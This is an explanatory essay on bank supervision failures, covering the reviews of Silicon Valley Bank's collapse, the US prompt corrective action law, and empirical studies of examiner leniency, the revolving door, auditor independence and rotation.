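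The rules themselves might have made less difference. Under the earlier requirements, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to correct the shortfall. It would also have had to deduct from its capital $1.9 billion of losses on bonds classified as available for sale, but not the much larger losses on its other bonds. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* acknowledge that higher requirements may not have prevented the failure.

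Staff also told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof while Randal Quarles was vice chair for supervision. No written policy required either change. The review's example is an enforcement action that staff dropped in 2021 because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The OIG's account of the same decision mentions consultations with Washington and California but not this reason. People whose work has just failed have a reason to blame their superiors, so the interviews need support from records made at the time. The OIG offers some independent support, because a Board official told it that the Board had understood the 2018 law as a message to lighten supervision.

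Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer, offered a different explanation in 2023 testimony, arguing that examiners had concentrated on process at the expense of financial risk. The list of open findings partly supports this, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or information security, and only one concerned interest rates. The OIG likewise observed that the large-bank programme tended to focus on how banks managed risk, and recommended more attention to financial indicators.

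But process and financial risk were hard to separate at SVB. Faults in two of the bank's processes, its stress test and its interest-rate model, hid how much cash and income it could lose. The regional examiners had also made the opposite mistake by keeping the ratings high because the bank was growing and profitable, even though they saw weak risk management year after year.

Newell's argument helps explain why supervisors overlooked the bond losses for so long, but not why they were slow to act on the liquidity and governance problems they had already found. Pressure from policymakers explains that slowness better, at least up to 2021. Neither explains well why the memorandum that officials began drafting in August 2022 took so long, since by then Quarles had left and supervisors had already agreed that the bank was poorly managed. That delay is more likely to have happened because so many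 offices had to agree.

### Whether it was capture

The Fed's review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors, and none of the published reviews describes SVB asking them to hold back a rating or the memorandum. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, did sit on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors until SVB failed. But Reserve Bank directors take no part in supervising individual banks, and the record does not connect Becker's seat with any of the delays.

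The argument about looser rules comes closer to an allegation of capture, because banks had wanted a higher threshold, and in 2015 Becker had asked Congress to raise it. If industry pressure produced weaker rules than the public interest called for, that would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, mainly of Congress and the Fed's leadership. Proving it would require evidence that the pressure changed the outcome, and that legislators had not simply concluded that banks of this size posed little danger to the financial system.

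Newell's explanation does not involve capture. Banks complain about findings on paperwork and procedure, so an examiner preoccupied with such findings is hardly serving the industry.

### The outside review of 2026

Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, called for an independent review in June 2023 and announced one after succeeding Barr as vice chair for supervision. *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* (Schroeder, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the Fed had just hired an outside firm. The firm was Starling, a consultancy. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Fed staff had carried out the first review quickly and with a limited scope, and that the new one was "not about assigning blame".

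The review was controversial from the start. A letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee accused her of wanting a "do-over" while she was again loosening bank rules. Senators later complained that Starling had a conflict of interest. In July they asked the Fed's inspector general to determine whether anyone had broken laws or procedures and whether the review wasted government money, according to a second letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Stephen Scott, who led the investigation, had promised "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

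Bowman announced the initial findings in a speech in London on 18 September 2026. She said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about SVB's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported that Starling blamed a long-standing culture of risk aversion. Examiners believed they were personally safer doing nothing than doing the wrong thing, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. An analysis commissioned by Starling also found no evidence that social media had started or accelerated the run, whereas Barr had said in his review that social media fuelled it.

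The phrase "knew, or should have known" leaves open whether supervisors failed to act or failed to notice. The earlier reviews suggest they did both. Supervisors had documented SVB's poor liquidity planning by March 2022, but they did not appreciate the danger from its bonds until much later.

Bowman also said that the 2018 law and the Fed's policies under it had not caused the delays, and that Quarles was not responsible because he had stepped down in October 2021. His departure date is a fair point about the delays of 2022, but it is less relevant to the years before, when SVB was growing fastest under regional supervision and staff dropped their first enforcement action. Staff can also keep habits they learned under a previous leader.

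The initial findings add little new evidence on these questions. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called it "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". The Fed did not release Starling's full report when Bowman announced the findings.

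### Changes to supervision since 2025

The Fed began changing its supervision before Starling had finished. In November 2025 it revised its ratings so that a large bank's parent company can have one "deficient" rating and still count as well managed. SVB's parent had exactly one such rating in August 2022. Under the revised ratings, it would still have lost its well-managed status, but only because of the bank's separate scores.

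That month the Fed also published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. This largely follows Newell's diagnosis and should make it harder for supervisors to neglect something like SVB's bond losses. But weak procedures are often visible before losses are. SVB's supervisors were already waiting for more evidence, and examiners who must show that a weakness is financially material may wait even longer before issuing a finding.

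Bowman has reduced the staff of the Fed's supervision division in Washington by about 30 percent, according to Once. This could speed up decisions if fewer people have to approve them, but it could also leave less capacity for the kind of surveillance that led to the June 2022 warning. A staff shortage had already contributed to the problem at SVB. Across the Federal Reserve System, the number of supervisors fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37 percent.

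In response to Starling's findings, examination teams must now send monthly reports to the heads of supervision about any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. This will bring examiners' doubts to someone with the authority to decide and record when that happened. The reports will help only if those leaders answer quickly, because waiting for a reply could otherwise become another reason for a team to delay. In late November 2026, Bowman was still citing the SVB review in support of her restructuring and calling for faster action (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*, 2026).

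### Who should review a supervisor's failure

An agency that investigates itself can get to its records and staff quickly, but it may have to admit that its own oversight was wrong. In 2022 Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington gave the San Francisco Fed's large-bank supervision the top rating, "strong", and wrote that the SVB team had shown superior ability. Barr's review disclosed this, which counts in its favour. Still, the review's conclusion that the rules had become too loose suited Barr, who wanted stricter ones.

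Bowman faces the same difficulty. She favours lighter rules, and she announced findings that such rules were not to blame. Starling's staff have no careers at the Fed to protect, but the Fed hired the firm and decides what it may publish. One of Starling's founders said the firm was "unable" to share the report without its client's permission.

The inspector general has the strongest claim to independence, because the law requires an investigation whenever a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, so Fed officials could not choose whether or when to hold one. An inspector general can also contradict an agency's leaders, as the NRC's did over Davis-Besse. But the Fed inspector general's seven recommendations on SVB all went to the Fed's supervision division and concerned its procedures and training. They did not address whether Congress or the Fed's governors had set the wrong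 policy.

Any reviewer has some weakness, so it helps if outsiders can check the evidence. The Fed released confidential supervisory material with its 2023 review, so readers who distrusted Barr's conclusions could compare them with the examiners' findings and ratings. They cannot check Bowman's account of Starling's work in the same way unless the Fed publishes the full report.

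## Prompt corrective action, a law meant to remove the choice to wait

No law set a deadline for Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors to finish their enforcement action, but US law does give supervisors less freedom once a bank's capital falls far enough. In December 1991, after the Bank Board had let hundreds of insolvent thrifts stay open, Congress passed rules called prompt corrective action. These require supervisors to take specified measures as a bank's capital falls through fixed thresholds. At the last threshold, they generally have to close the bank while it still has some capital left. Supervisors mostly followed this rule in the wave of failures after 2007, yet the failed banks cost the insurance fund a larger share of their assets than in the 1980s.

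### From well capitalised to closure

The law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, defines five categories of bank. The table gives the main thresholds that applied in the crisis, from GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011). The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, while the risk-based ratio gives safer assets less weight. A bank that misses the threshold for either ratio falls into a lower category.

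| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | Plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | Forced share sale, merger or other strong measures |
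| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible capital of 2% of assets or less | Not used | Closure within 90 days, with exceptions |

A hypothetical bank has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital, all of it tangible, which gives it a leverage ratio of 6 percent. In this example, only that ratio matters. The bank writes off $15 million of bad loans, which reduces both its capital and its assets and leaves it adequately capitalised at 4.6 percent.

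Another $10 million of losses takes the bank to 3.6 percent. The bank now generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and the supervisor may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions. If another company controls the bank, that company must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets (about $49 million here). Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank's assets may not grow from one quarter to the next. A rule like this would have stopped insolvent thrifts from doubling in size in the 1980s.

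After the bank loses another $10 million, its ratio is 2.6 percent and the supervisor must take at least one strong measure. The law favours making the bank sell shares or merge, restricting its dealings with affiliated companies, and capping the interest it pays on deposits at the going local rate. The supervisor can also order the bank to dismiss directors and executives. The bank cannot pay bonuses to senior executives without the supervisor's approval.

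A final $8 million loss leaves the bank with $17 million of capital, or 1.8 percent of assets, which makes it critically undercapitalised. Within 90 days the supervisor must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, where an official takes control of it. The supervisor can take another course only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor records why it would save the insurance fund more in the long run. That exception expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes the decision again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about a year, it can stay open only if it is solvent, is keeping to its plan and meets several other conditions. The heads of the supervisory agency and the FDIC must also certify that they do not expect it to fail.

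The deadline therefore leaves regulators some discretion. Karolyi, in research on bank closures, notes that they can also close a bank above the 2 percent line and may spare one below it if it has an adequate plan.

The 1991 Act also limited the FDIC's choices after a closure. Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, explain that the FDIC could previously use any method that cost less than paying off the depositors and liquidating the bank. It must now use the cheapest. Suppose liquidation would cost the fund $200 million, and offers from two buyers would cost it $190 million and $150 million. The FDIC could once have accepted either offer, but now it must take the one that costs $150 million. The government can override this rule if it decides that the bank's failure threatens the wider financial system.

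Supervisors also have to answer for expensive failures. When a bank causes a "material loss" to the insurance fund, the supervisor's inspector general has about six months to report on why the loss occurred and how the supervisor applied the triggers. The threshold, now normally $50 million, was $200 million in 2010 and 2011, when banks were failing every week.

### What happened after 2007

Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. GAO found that 270 of them failed in that period and that each failure cost the insurance fund money. Among the other 299 banks, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were independent and out of trouble.

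Another 25 banks failed without entering the three lowest categories. Their median loss to the fund was 29.1 percent of assets, compared with 27.7 percent for the banks that had gone through the process. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' condition, the process appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

This comparison misses banks that raised capital early to stay clear of the thresholds and so never failed. *Did Banking Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Fessenden and colleagues, 2015) looks for that effect by comparing established small and mid-sized banks in 1986–92 and 2007–13. It reports that 5.6 percent failed in the first period and 4.6 percent in the second, although the second recession was far worse. It estimates that 11.6 percent of the earlier banks would have failed under the later conditions, while only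 1.4 percent of the later banks would have failed under the earlier ones. The main improvement was higher capital, which the paper attributes to the triggers and to an international agreement on capital requirements.

The study cannot separate those two causes from each other or from the government's rescue programmes, and it leaves out the largest banks. *FDIC Resolution Tasks and Approaches* (Shibut and de Verges, 2020) found that the FDIC dealt with less than a third as many failures in 2008–13 as in 1980–94, but that the banks that failed in the later period had more assets in total.

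The result for losses was much worse. The FDIC lost about 14 percent of failed banks' assets in the earlier period and 24 percent in the later one. Neither the growth in risky property lending nor the deeper recession explains the increase. Balla, Mazur and colleagues (2019) repeat this finding in *A comparison of community bank failures and FDIC losses*.

### Why losses stayed high

Supervisors closed banks sooner in the second period, judging by the banks' own books. The average failed bank had capital of about −1.5 percent of assets in the quarter before failure in the first period, and +1.5 percent in the second. But the books overstated what the assets would sell for. Balla and colleagues estimate that a failed bank's assets were typically worth 75 to 85 percent of their book value in a crisis.

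The hypothetical bank closed with $957 million in assets on its books and $940 million in debts. If the assets are really worth 80 percent of book value, or $766 million, the shortfall is $174 million, before counting closure costs and anything a buyer pays for the bank's branches and customers. For a bank this size, closing at +1.5 percent instead of −1.5 percent saves only about $29 million.

Capital is a late signal because a bank's capital falls only when the bank recognises a loss. Forty percent of the 270 failed banks were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they entered prompt corrective action, so the milder measures never had time to work. GAO found that bad loans, scarce liquid assets and heavy lending to one sector gave one or two years' warning of failure. For a typical bank, an increase of one standard deviation in bad loans raised the chance of failing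 within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent.

Supervisors usually knew about the trouble by then. GAO found that more than four-fifths of 252 failed banks had been on a watch list, typically for about 21 months before they failed. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last six months. That share fell to 22 percent among later failures. The 1991 Act restricted forbearance only late in a bank's decline, so supervisors could still wait during the earlier years, when action might have helped most.

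Congress originally meant to limit regulators' discretion even before a bank's capital fell. A companion section of the Act required them to set numerical standards for a bank's asset quality and earnings, so that they would act earlier. In 1994 Congress dropped the requirement for numbers and let regulators issue guidelines instead. They rarely used the section after that.

Banks can also delay the signal. When a developer stops paying 6 percent interest on a $10 million loan, the bank can still record $600,000 of income a year if it claims to expect the money. Its reported capital may rise while the loan goes bad. Balla and her co-authors found that banks with more of this uncollected interest were more likely to fail and cost the FDIC more when they did. Some uncollected interest is harmless, such as interest on a farm loan that falls due after the harvest, but the pattern suggests some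 banks were slow to admit losses.

Supervisors share responsibility for late recognition of losses because examiners can press a bank to write down its loans. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated what earlier recognition would have saved. They applied the existing 2 percent closure threshold after writing down each bank's bad assets. By that measure, the 433 banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014 had crossed the threshold an average of 12 to 18 months before closure, according to Florida Atlantic University. The delay may have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the FDIC's $49.8 billion bill.

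That is an upper estimate and, like Bartholomew's study of thrifts, it covers only institutions that closed. Still, it suggests that generous loan values can defeat a closure rule even if no one waives it, much as the Bank Board's accounting defeated its capital requirement.

### Why the trigger never fired at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital at the end of 2022 was more than 7 percent of its assets, above the 5 percent leverage ratio a bank needs to count as well capitalised. Subtracting its unrecorded bond losses would have cut that capital from $15.5 billion to $0.3 billion, or about 0.15 percent of assets. The closure threshold for a bank with $200 billion in assets is $4 billion of capital.

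The market value of the bonds was also an incomplete measure of the bank's health. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, as long as customers leave them there. SVB's customers could withdraw at any time, so any assessment of its solvency depended on a guess about whether they would.

GAO had described a similar weakness twelve years earlier. The 25 banks that failed without entering the process may have had more capital than other failed banks, but fewer assets they could sell quickly or less reliable funding. Regulators told GAO that banks with sudden cash shortages had often failed before their capital fell below a threshold.

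The Act also lets supervisors treat a bank more strictly than its capital alone would require if they find it in an unsafe condition. But they can only move a well-capitalised bank down to adequately capitalised, which would not have forced SVB to raise capital or sell bonds. To require more, supervisors had to use their ordinary powers, which carried no deadline.

### The case for discretion

Economists and officials still disagree about whether supervisors are usually too slow or too strict. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) describes both the complaint that they delay and the complaint that they restrict credit too much. Setting a fixed trigger to reduce one error increases the other. If the threshold is high, supervisors will intervene in banks that would have recovered, and healthy banks will spend money to stay above it. If it is low, supervisors will intervene too late in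 many failing banks.

A trigger can also worsen a panic. In a recession many banks lose capital at once, and rules that make them all stop growing or sell assets may depress prices and weaken other banks. An industry group told GAO that the thresholds prevent banks from drawing on capital when they most need it. Investors may refuse to invest in a troubled bank if they expect the supervisor to close it within months.

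There is also a theoretical case for some delay. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* presents a model in which uninsured depositors start to withdraw after bad news and the regulator decides when to step in. In the model, if fast intervention minimises public losses, it is not the best policy. This is a good reason not to judge a closure rule only by how much it saves the insurer. But it does not show that real supervisors, who face career and political pressures, would choose the right delay.

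Using evidence from the 1980s, Hundtofte estimates that stricter treatment of distressed banks could have avoided the recession of 1990–91. That is a large claim to base on differences between states, but the evidence does count against the assumption that leniency protects the economy.

Fixed rules also help officials who want to act. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day rule gave state supervisors the authority to close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. It also gave the FDIC time to show a failing bank's books to possible buyers, who then bid more. On balance, a mandatory backstop seems worth having if supervisors do not treat it as the normal time to act.

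### What a trigger needs

A useful trigger depends on a measure that changes while the firm can still recover. Early measures are less reliable, so they should lead to milder action. A rise in bad loans might justify a halt to growth and a written plan, both of which a supervisor can reverse if the alarm proves false, but closure should require stronger evidence. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers of this kind, and 26 of the 28 specialists who answered its question on asset quality thought such a trigger would help. The FDIC was wary of measures other than capital and warned of unintended consequences. In the 1990s, regulators had tried to build a measure of concentrated lending into their capital rules, but could not find one reliable enough.

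The firm should also have little influence over the measure. Banks have some influence over their reported capital because they value their own loans, and they can influence a count of bad loans if they decide which loans are bad. SVB brought its measured interest-rate risk back within its limit by changing an assumption in its model, but it could not have changed the market price of its bonds. AI capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to how a model performs in tests, raise the same problem if the developer runs the tests.

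Finally, waiving the trigger has to be hard for the supervisor. The Bank Board could lower its capital requirements by itself, and it also oversaw the fund that paid for the resulting losses. The 1991 Act bars regulators from setting the closure threshold below a fixed minimum, and it requires a supervisor who wants to delay closure to give written reasons, get the FDIC's agreement and decide again every 90 days. This agreement is a real check when another agency supervises the bank, because the FDIC has to pay if the delay goes wrong. It is a weaker check at the many state-chartered banks that the FDIC supervises itself, because the FDIC then has to approve its own request to wait.

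## What controlled studies show about familiarity, career incentives and rotation

Investigators study banks that fail and aircraft that crash, so their reports cannot show how often supervisors grew just as close to firms that never got into trouble, or what a different supervisor would have done at the same firm. Economists have looked for cases in which something close to chance decided who checked a firm, so that they could compare similar firms. Their results give only limited support to the idea that officials become lenient once they know a firm well or hope to work in its industry.

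### State and federal examiners at the same banks

An American bank can choose between a national and a state charter, and the choice largely determines who supervises it. Comparing state supervisors with federal ones is therefore misleading, because a bank that expects trouble may choose the supervisor it thinks will be more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by studying banks supervised by both. To reduce bureaucracy, a 1994 law let state and federal examiners alternate in examining healthy state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule did not depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should have systematically examined banks at worse times.

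Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades at these banks, while state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal examiners, but their lending did not slow. Some began adjusting their books in the six months before a federal examination, so a predictable schedule evidently gave them time to prepare.

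The gap alone does not show which group was right, but other results suggest that the state examiners were too soft. Bank failures were more common in states with a larger gap, and a bank whose own gap was one standard deviation larger was 40 percent more likely to become a problem bank later. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these are correlations and that leniency may not have caused the failures.

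The study also examined the start of the alternation, before which state and federal examiners had both overseen these banks continuously. Once the examiners began taking turns, the banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed. Alternating supervision was more lenient than joint oversight, even though federal examiners still conducted every other exam.

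State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by about 50 percent. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, were less lenient. Leniency was not clearly related to measures of corruption in state government.

Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that hopes of a bank job made examiners lenient. States where more examiners moved into finance were stricter. But the researchers used the same figure, taken from online CVs, to measure both how able a state's examiners were and how tempted they might have been by such jobs. Able examiners may be both stricter and more likely to be hired, which could hide any effect of temptation.

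One examination can also affect later ones. Verner uses the same alternation to study the financial crisis, reasoning that a bank identified as troubled early on was likely to get more scrutiny throughout. A lenient first rating could reduce later scrutiny, much as good ratings reduced inspections at Davis-Besse.

### When the firm no longer pays its auditor

Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on a similar conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Private firms carry out most of these audits, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

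As safeguards, the system already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

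The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
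4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants that had stayed in the old system. The table shows how many readings of airborne particles fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

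| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges reported that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors.

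Plants in the new system then polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The plants had reason to take the audits seriously, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment.

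Every plant in the new system received all the changes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A flat fee from a central fund does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. The pollution auditors reported jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the timing.

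The results also count against relying on rotation alone. Auditors were filing false reports on a large scale even though none could stay at a plant for more than three years. If a plant picks each new auditor, every candidate has a reason to want a reputation for leniency.

### Two theories about future jobs

An official who hopes to work in the industry might go easy on a firm to win its favour. Economists call this the rent-seeking hypothesis. But the official might be especially tough, because a hard-fought case shows future employers how well he or she knows the rules. This is the human capital hypothesis. The best studies support different hypotheses for different agencies.

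deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, found mostly toughness at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. They followed 336 of its trial lawyers, who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had obtained tougher outcomes while they were still at the agency.

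An earlier version, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), compares lawyers who joined firms doing a middling amount of SEC work with lawyers who joined firms at the 75th percentile for such work. The second group's cases had brought in 28 percent more in damages and had been more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and to charges against the chief executive.

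The study found some signs of favour-seeking. On certain measures, results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC lawyers. The larger limitation is that the study covers only cases the SEC had already filed. A lawyer who wanted to help a firm could argue for dropping the investigation, and dropped investigations are not in the data. Forbearance often takes that form, so the study provides little evidence about it.

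Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators. More of them moved to industry at times and in states where regulators issued more of their most severe orders, whereas fewer should have moved if examiners traded leniency for jobs. Even more people joined the regulators in those periods. Lucca and colleagues suggest that people join to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. If so, the danger would be needlessly complicated rules rather than leniency.

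Lucca and colleagues call this test somewhat naive. It uses totals for whole agencies and states, so it cannot show whether a particular examiner spared the bank that later hired him. The study gives clearer evidence of a staffing problem. About 88 percent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with only 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff tended to leave sooner, and more people left during economic booms, when banks tend to take on risks that cause losses later.

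The strongest evidence of favour-seeking comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office assigns applications more or less at random to examiners within a specialised group. Law firms prepare most applications, and many like to hire former examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

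Patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to a firm that later hired them than to other firms. An examiner who normally approved 60 of every 100 applications would have approved about 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether firms were hiring examiners who already liked their work, which would produce the same pattern without any favour-seeking. Examiners who later left also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have been looking for work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, whose location was a good predictor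 of where they would find a job, but examiners who stayed at the agency did not. Job prospects explain these results better than a liking for one firm's work does, and an unspoken expectation of a job would have the same effect as an explicit deal.

The findings on SEC lawyers and patent examiners can both be right. deHaan and colleagues mainly compare lawyers with one another, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how the same examiner treated different firms. An official could be tougher than most colleagues and still go easy on a likely employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies of credit rating analysts who later joined companies they had rated. Both found that the analysts had rated those companies slightly higher, and one found that the analysts were also more accurate overall.

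The kind of work probably matters too. A large court award against a company is public evidence of a lawyer's skill, but a patent refusal mostly annoys the firm that filed the application. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, described the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive. A 2025 literature survey on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, found that conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency.

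Bank examiners have something in common with both groups. They work in teams and their managers review their findings, so they have less individual discretion than patent examiners. Most of their decisions are confidential, so they have less chance than SEC lawyers to impress the public or a rival firm. Neither Lucca and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues connect an individual examiner's decisions with a later employer, so their results cannot show whether job prospects influenced someone like Michael Silva, who left the New York Fed for GE Capital.

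### What happens when supervisors move away

Two studies of field offices found that banks became less safe when their supervisors moved farther away. If being close to a bank made supervisors lenient, the banks should have become safer.

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, studied what banks did after a US regulator closed the office that had supervised them. The banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks in the same area at the same time. The researchers' summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), reports stronger effects where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its regulator. They argue that distance makes it harder for supervisors to collect soft information, the kind that does not appear in a bank's accounts, and that the benefits of local supervision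 outweigh any conflicts of interest it creates.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, also found more lending and risk-taking after closures. The affected banks had larger loan losses and failed more often during the 2008–09 crisis. Nearby supervisors had apparently made banks set aside money for bad loans sooner and restricted large cash payouts. They had also given advice that improved banks' returns for the risk they took.

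Besides changing the distance to banks, an office closure may lead experienced examiners to quit, and their replacements have to learn about each bank from the beginning. The results on driving time suggest that distance itself matters, but this loss of familiarity with the banks could explain part of the effect.

These findings need not conflict with the leniency of state examiners, who also work close to the banks they supervise, because supervisors can be near a bank without depending on its prosperity. A closure changes how far examiners are from a bank, while the alternation changes which government they work for. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they were protecting the local economy more than people they had come to know.

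The studies of field office closures support keeping supervisors within easy reach of banks, but they do not test whether examiners should work in a bank's building, as the New York Fed's teams did for years.

### How much examiners differ from one another

Changing the examiner can change a bank's rating even if neither examiner is biased toward the bank. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that US examiners use considerable discretion and that some are consistently tougher than others. They disagree partly because they weight the same problems differently. A tougher examiner leads a bank to raise capital and cut lending for years, and banks may also lend less just because they cannot predict how strict the next examiner will be.

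But removing the examiners' judgement would make the ratings worse, because ratings that include it predict a bank's later decline better than a simple model based only on hard data. Machine-learning models do better than the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks, but they do not reproduce the examiners' broader assessments. The study supports moderate limits on the weight examiners can give their subjective judgements, which would make ratings more accurate and more consistent.

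These results complicate the case for rotation. If a new examiner lowers a rating, the previous one may have been too friendly with the bank, or the new one may just be stricter by temperament. An agency cannot tell which explanation is right from one change of examiner, but it can compare each examiner's ratings across many banks.

It could also have two examiners rate the same bank separately. If their random errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, averaging the two ratings reduces it to σ/√2, or by about 29 percent. The gain shrinks if the examiners discuss the bank first, because their errors are no longer independent. Averaging also does not reduce a bias they share, such as a belief that a profitable bank must be well run.

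### Rotation, job bans, payment and second reviewers

The evidence supports independent checks more strongly than it supports rotating individual officials. None of these studies isolates the effect of reassigning a bank from one examiner to another, which is what rotation means at most agencies. The closest evidence is on alternating between agencies, which was more lenient than having both agencies present. Frequent rotation could also cause examiners to miss more problems if experienced examiners are better at finding them, as the state comparisons suggest. Agencies could reduce this risk by replacing one team member at a time and making some visits at short notice.

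The patent study gives some reason to worry that the prospect of later jobs influences officials' decisions. But a ban on joining firms that an official has overseen would miss part of the problem, because patent examiners also favoured nearby firms that never hired them. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would cover those firms but might discourage able people from joining the agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results alone to justify such bans, partly because the prospect of a better job may also make examiners work harder. A more limited measure would be for agencies to review an official's past decisions about a firm when that firm hires the official. Agencies would need good records, and the reviews would deter favours only if officials knew about them in advance.

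The case for independent payment is strongest where the firm would otherwise choose its own checker. The Gujarat experiment tested independent payment directly, but only together with random assignment and repeat measurements. The evidence on fees paid to government supervisors is less clear. State banking departments charge larger banks higher fees, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that state examiners were especially lenient toward larger banks. The fees could explain this, but so could the fact that larger banks employ more people and are harder to understand.

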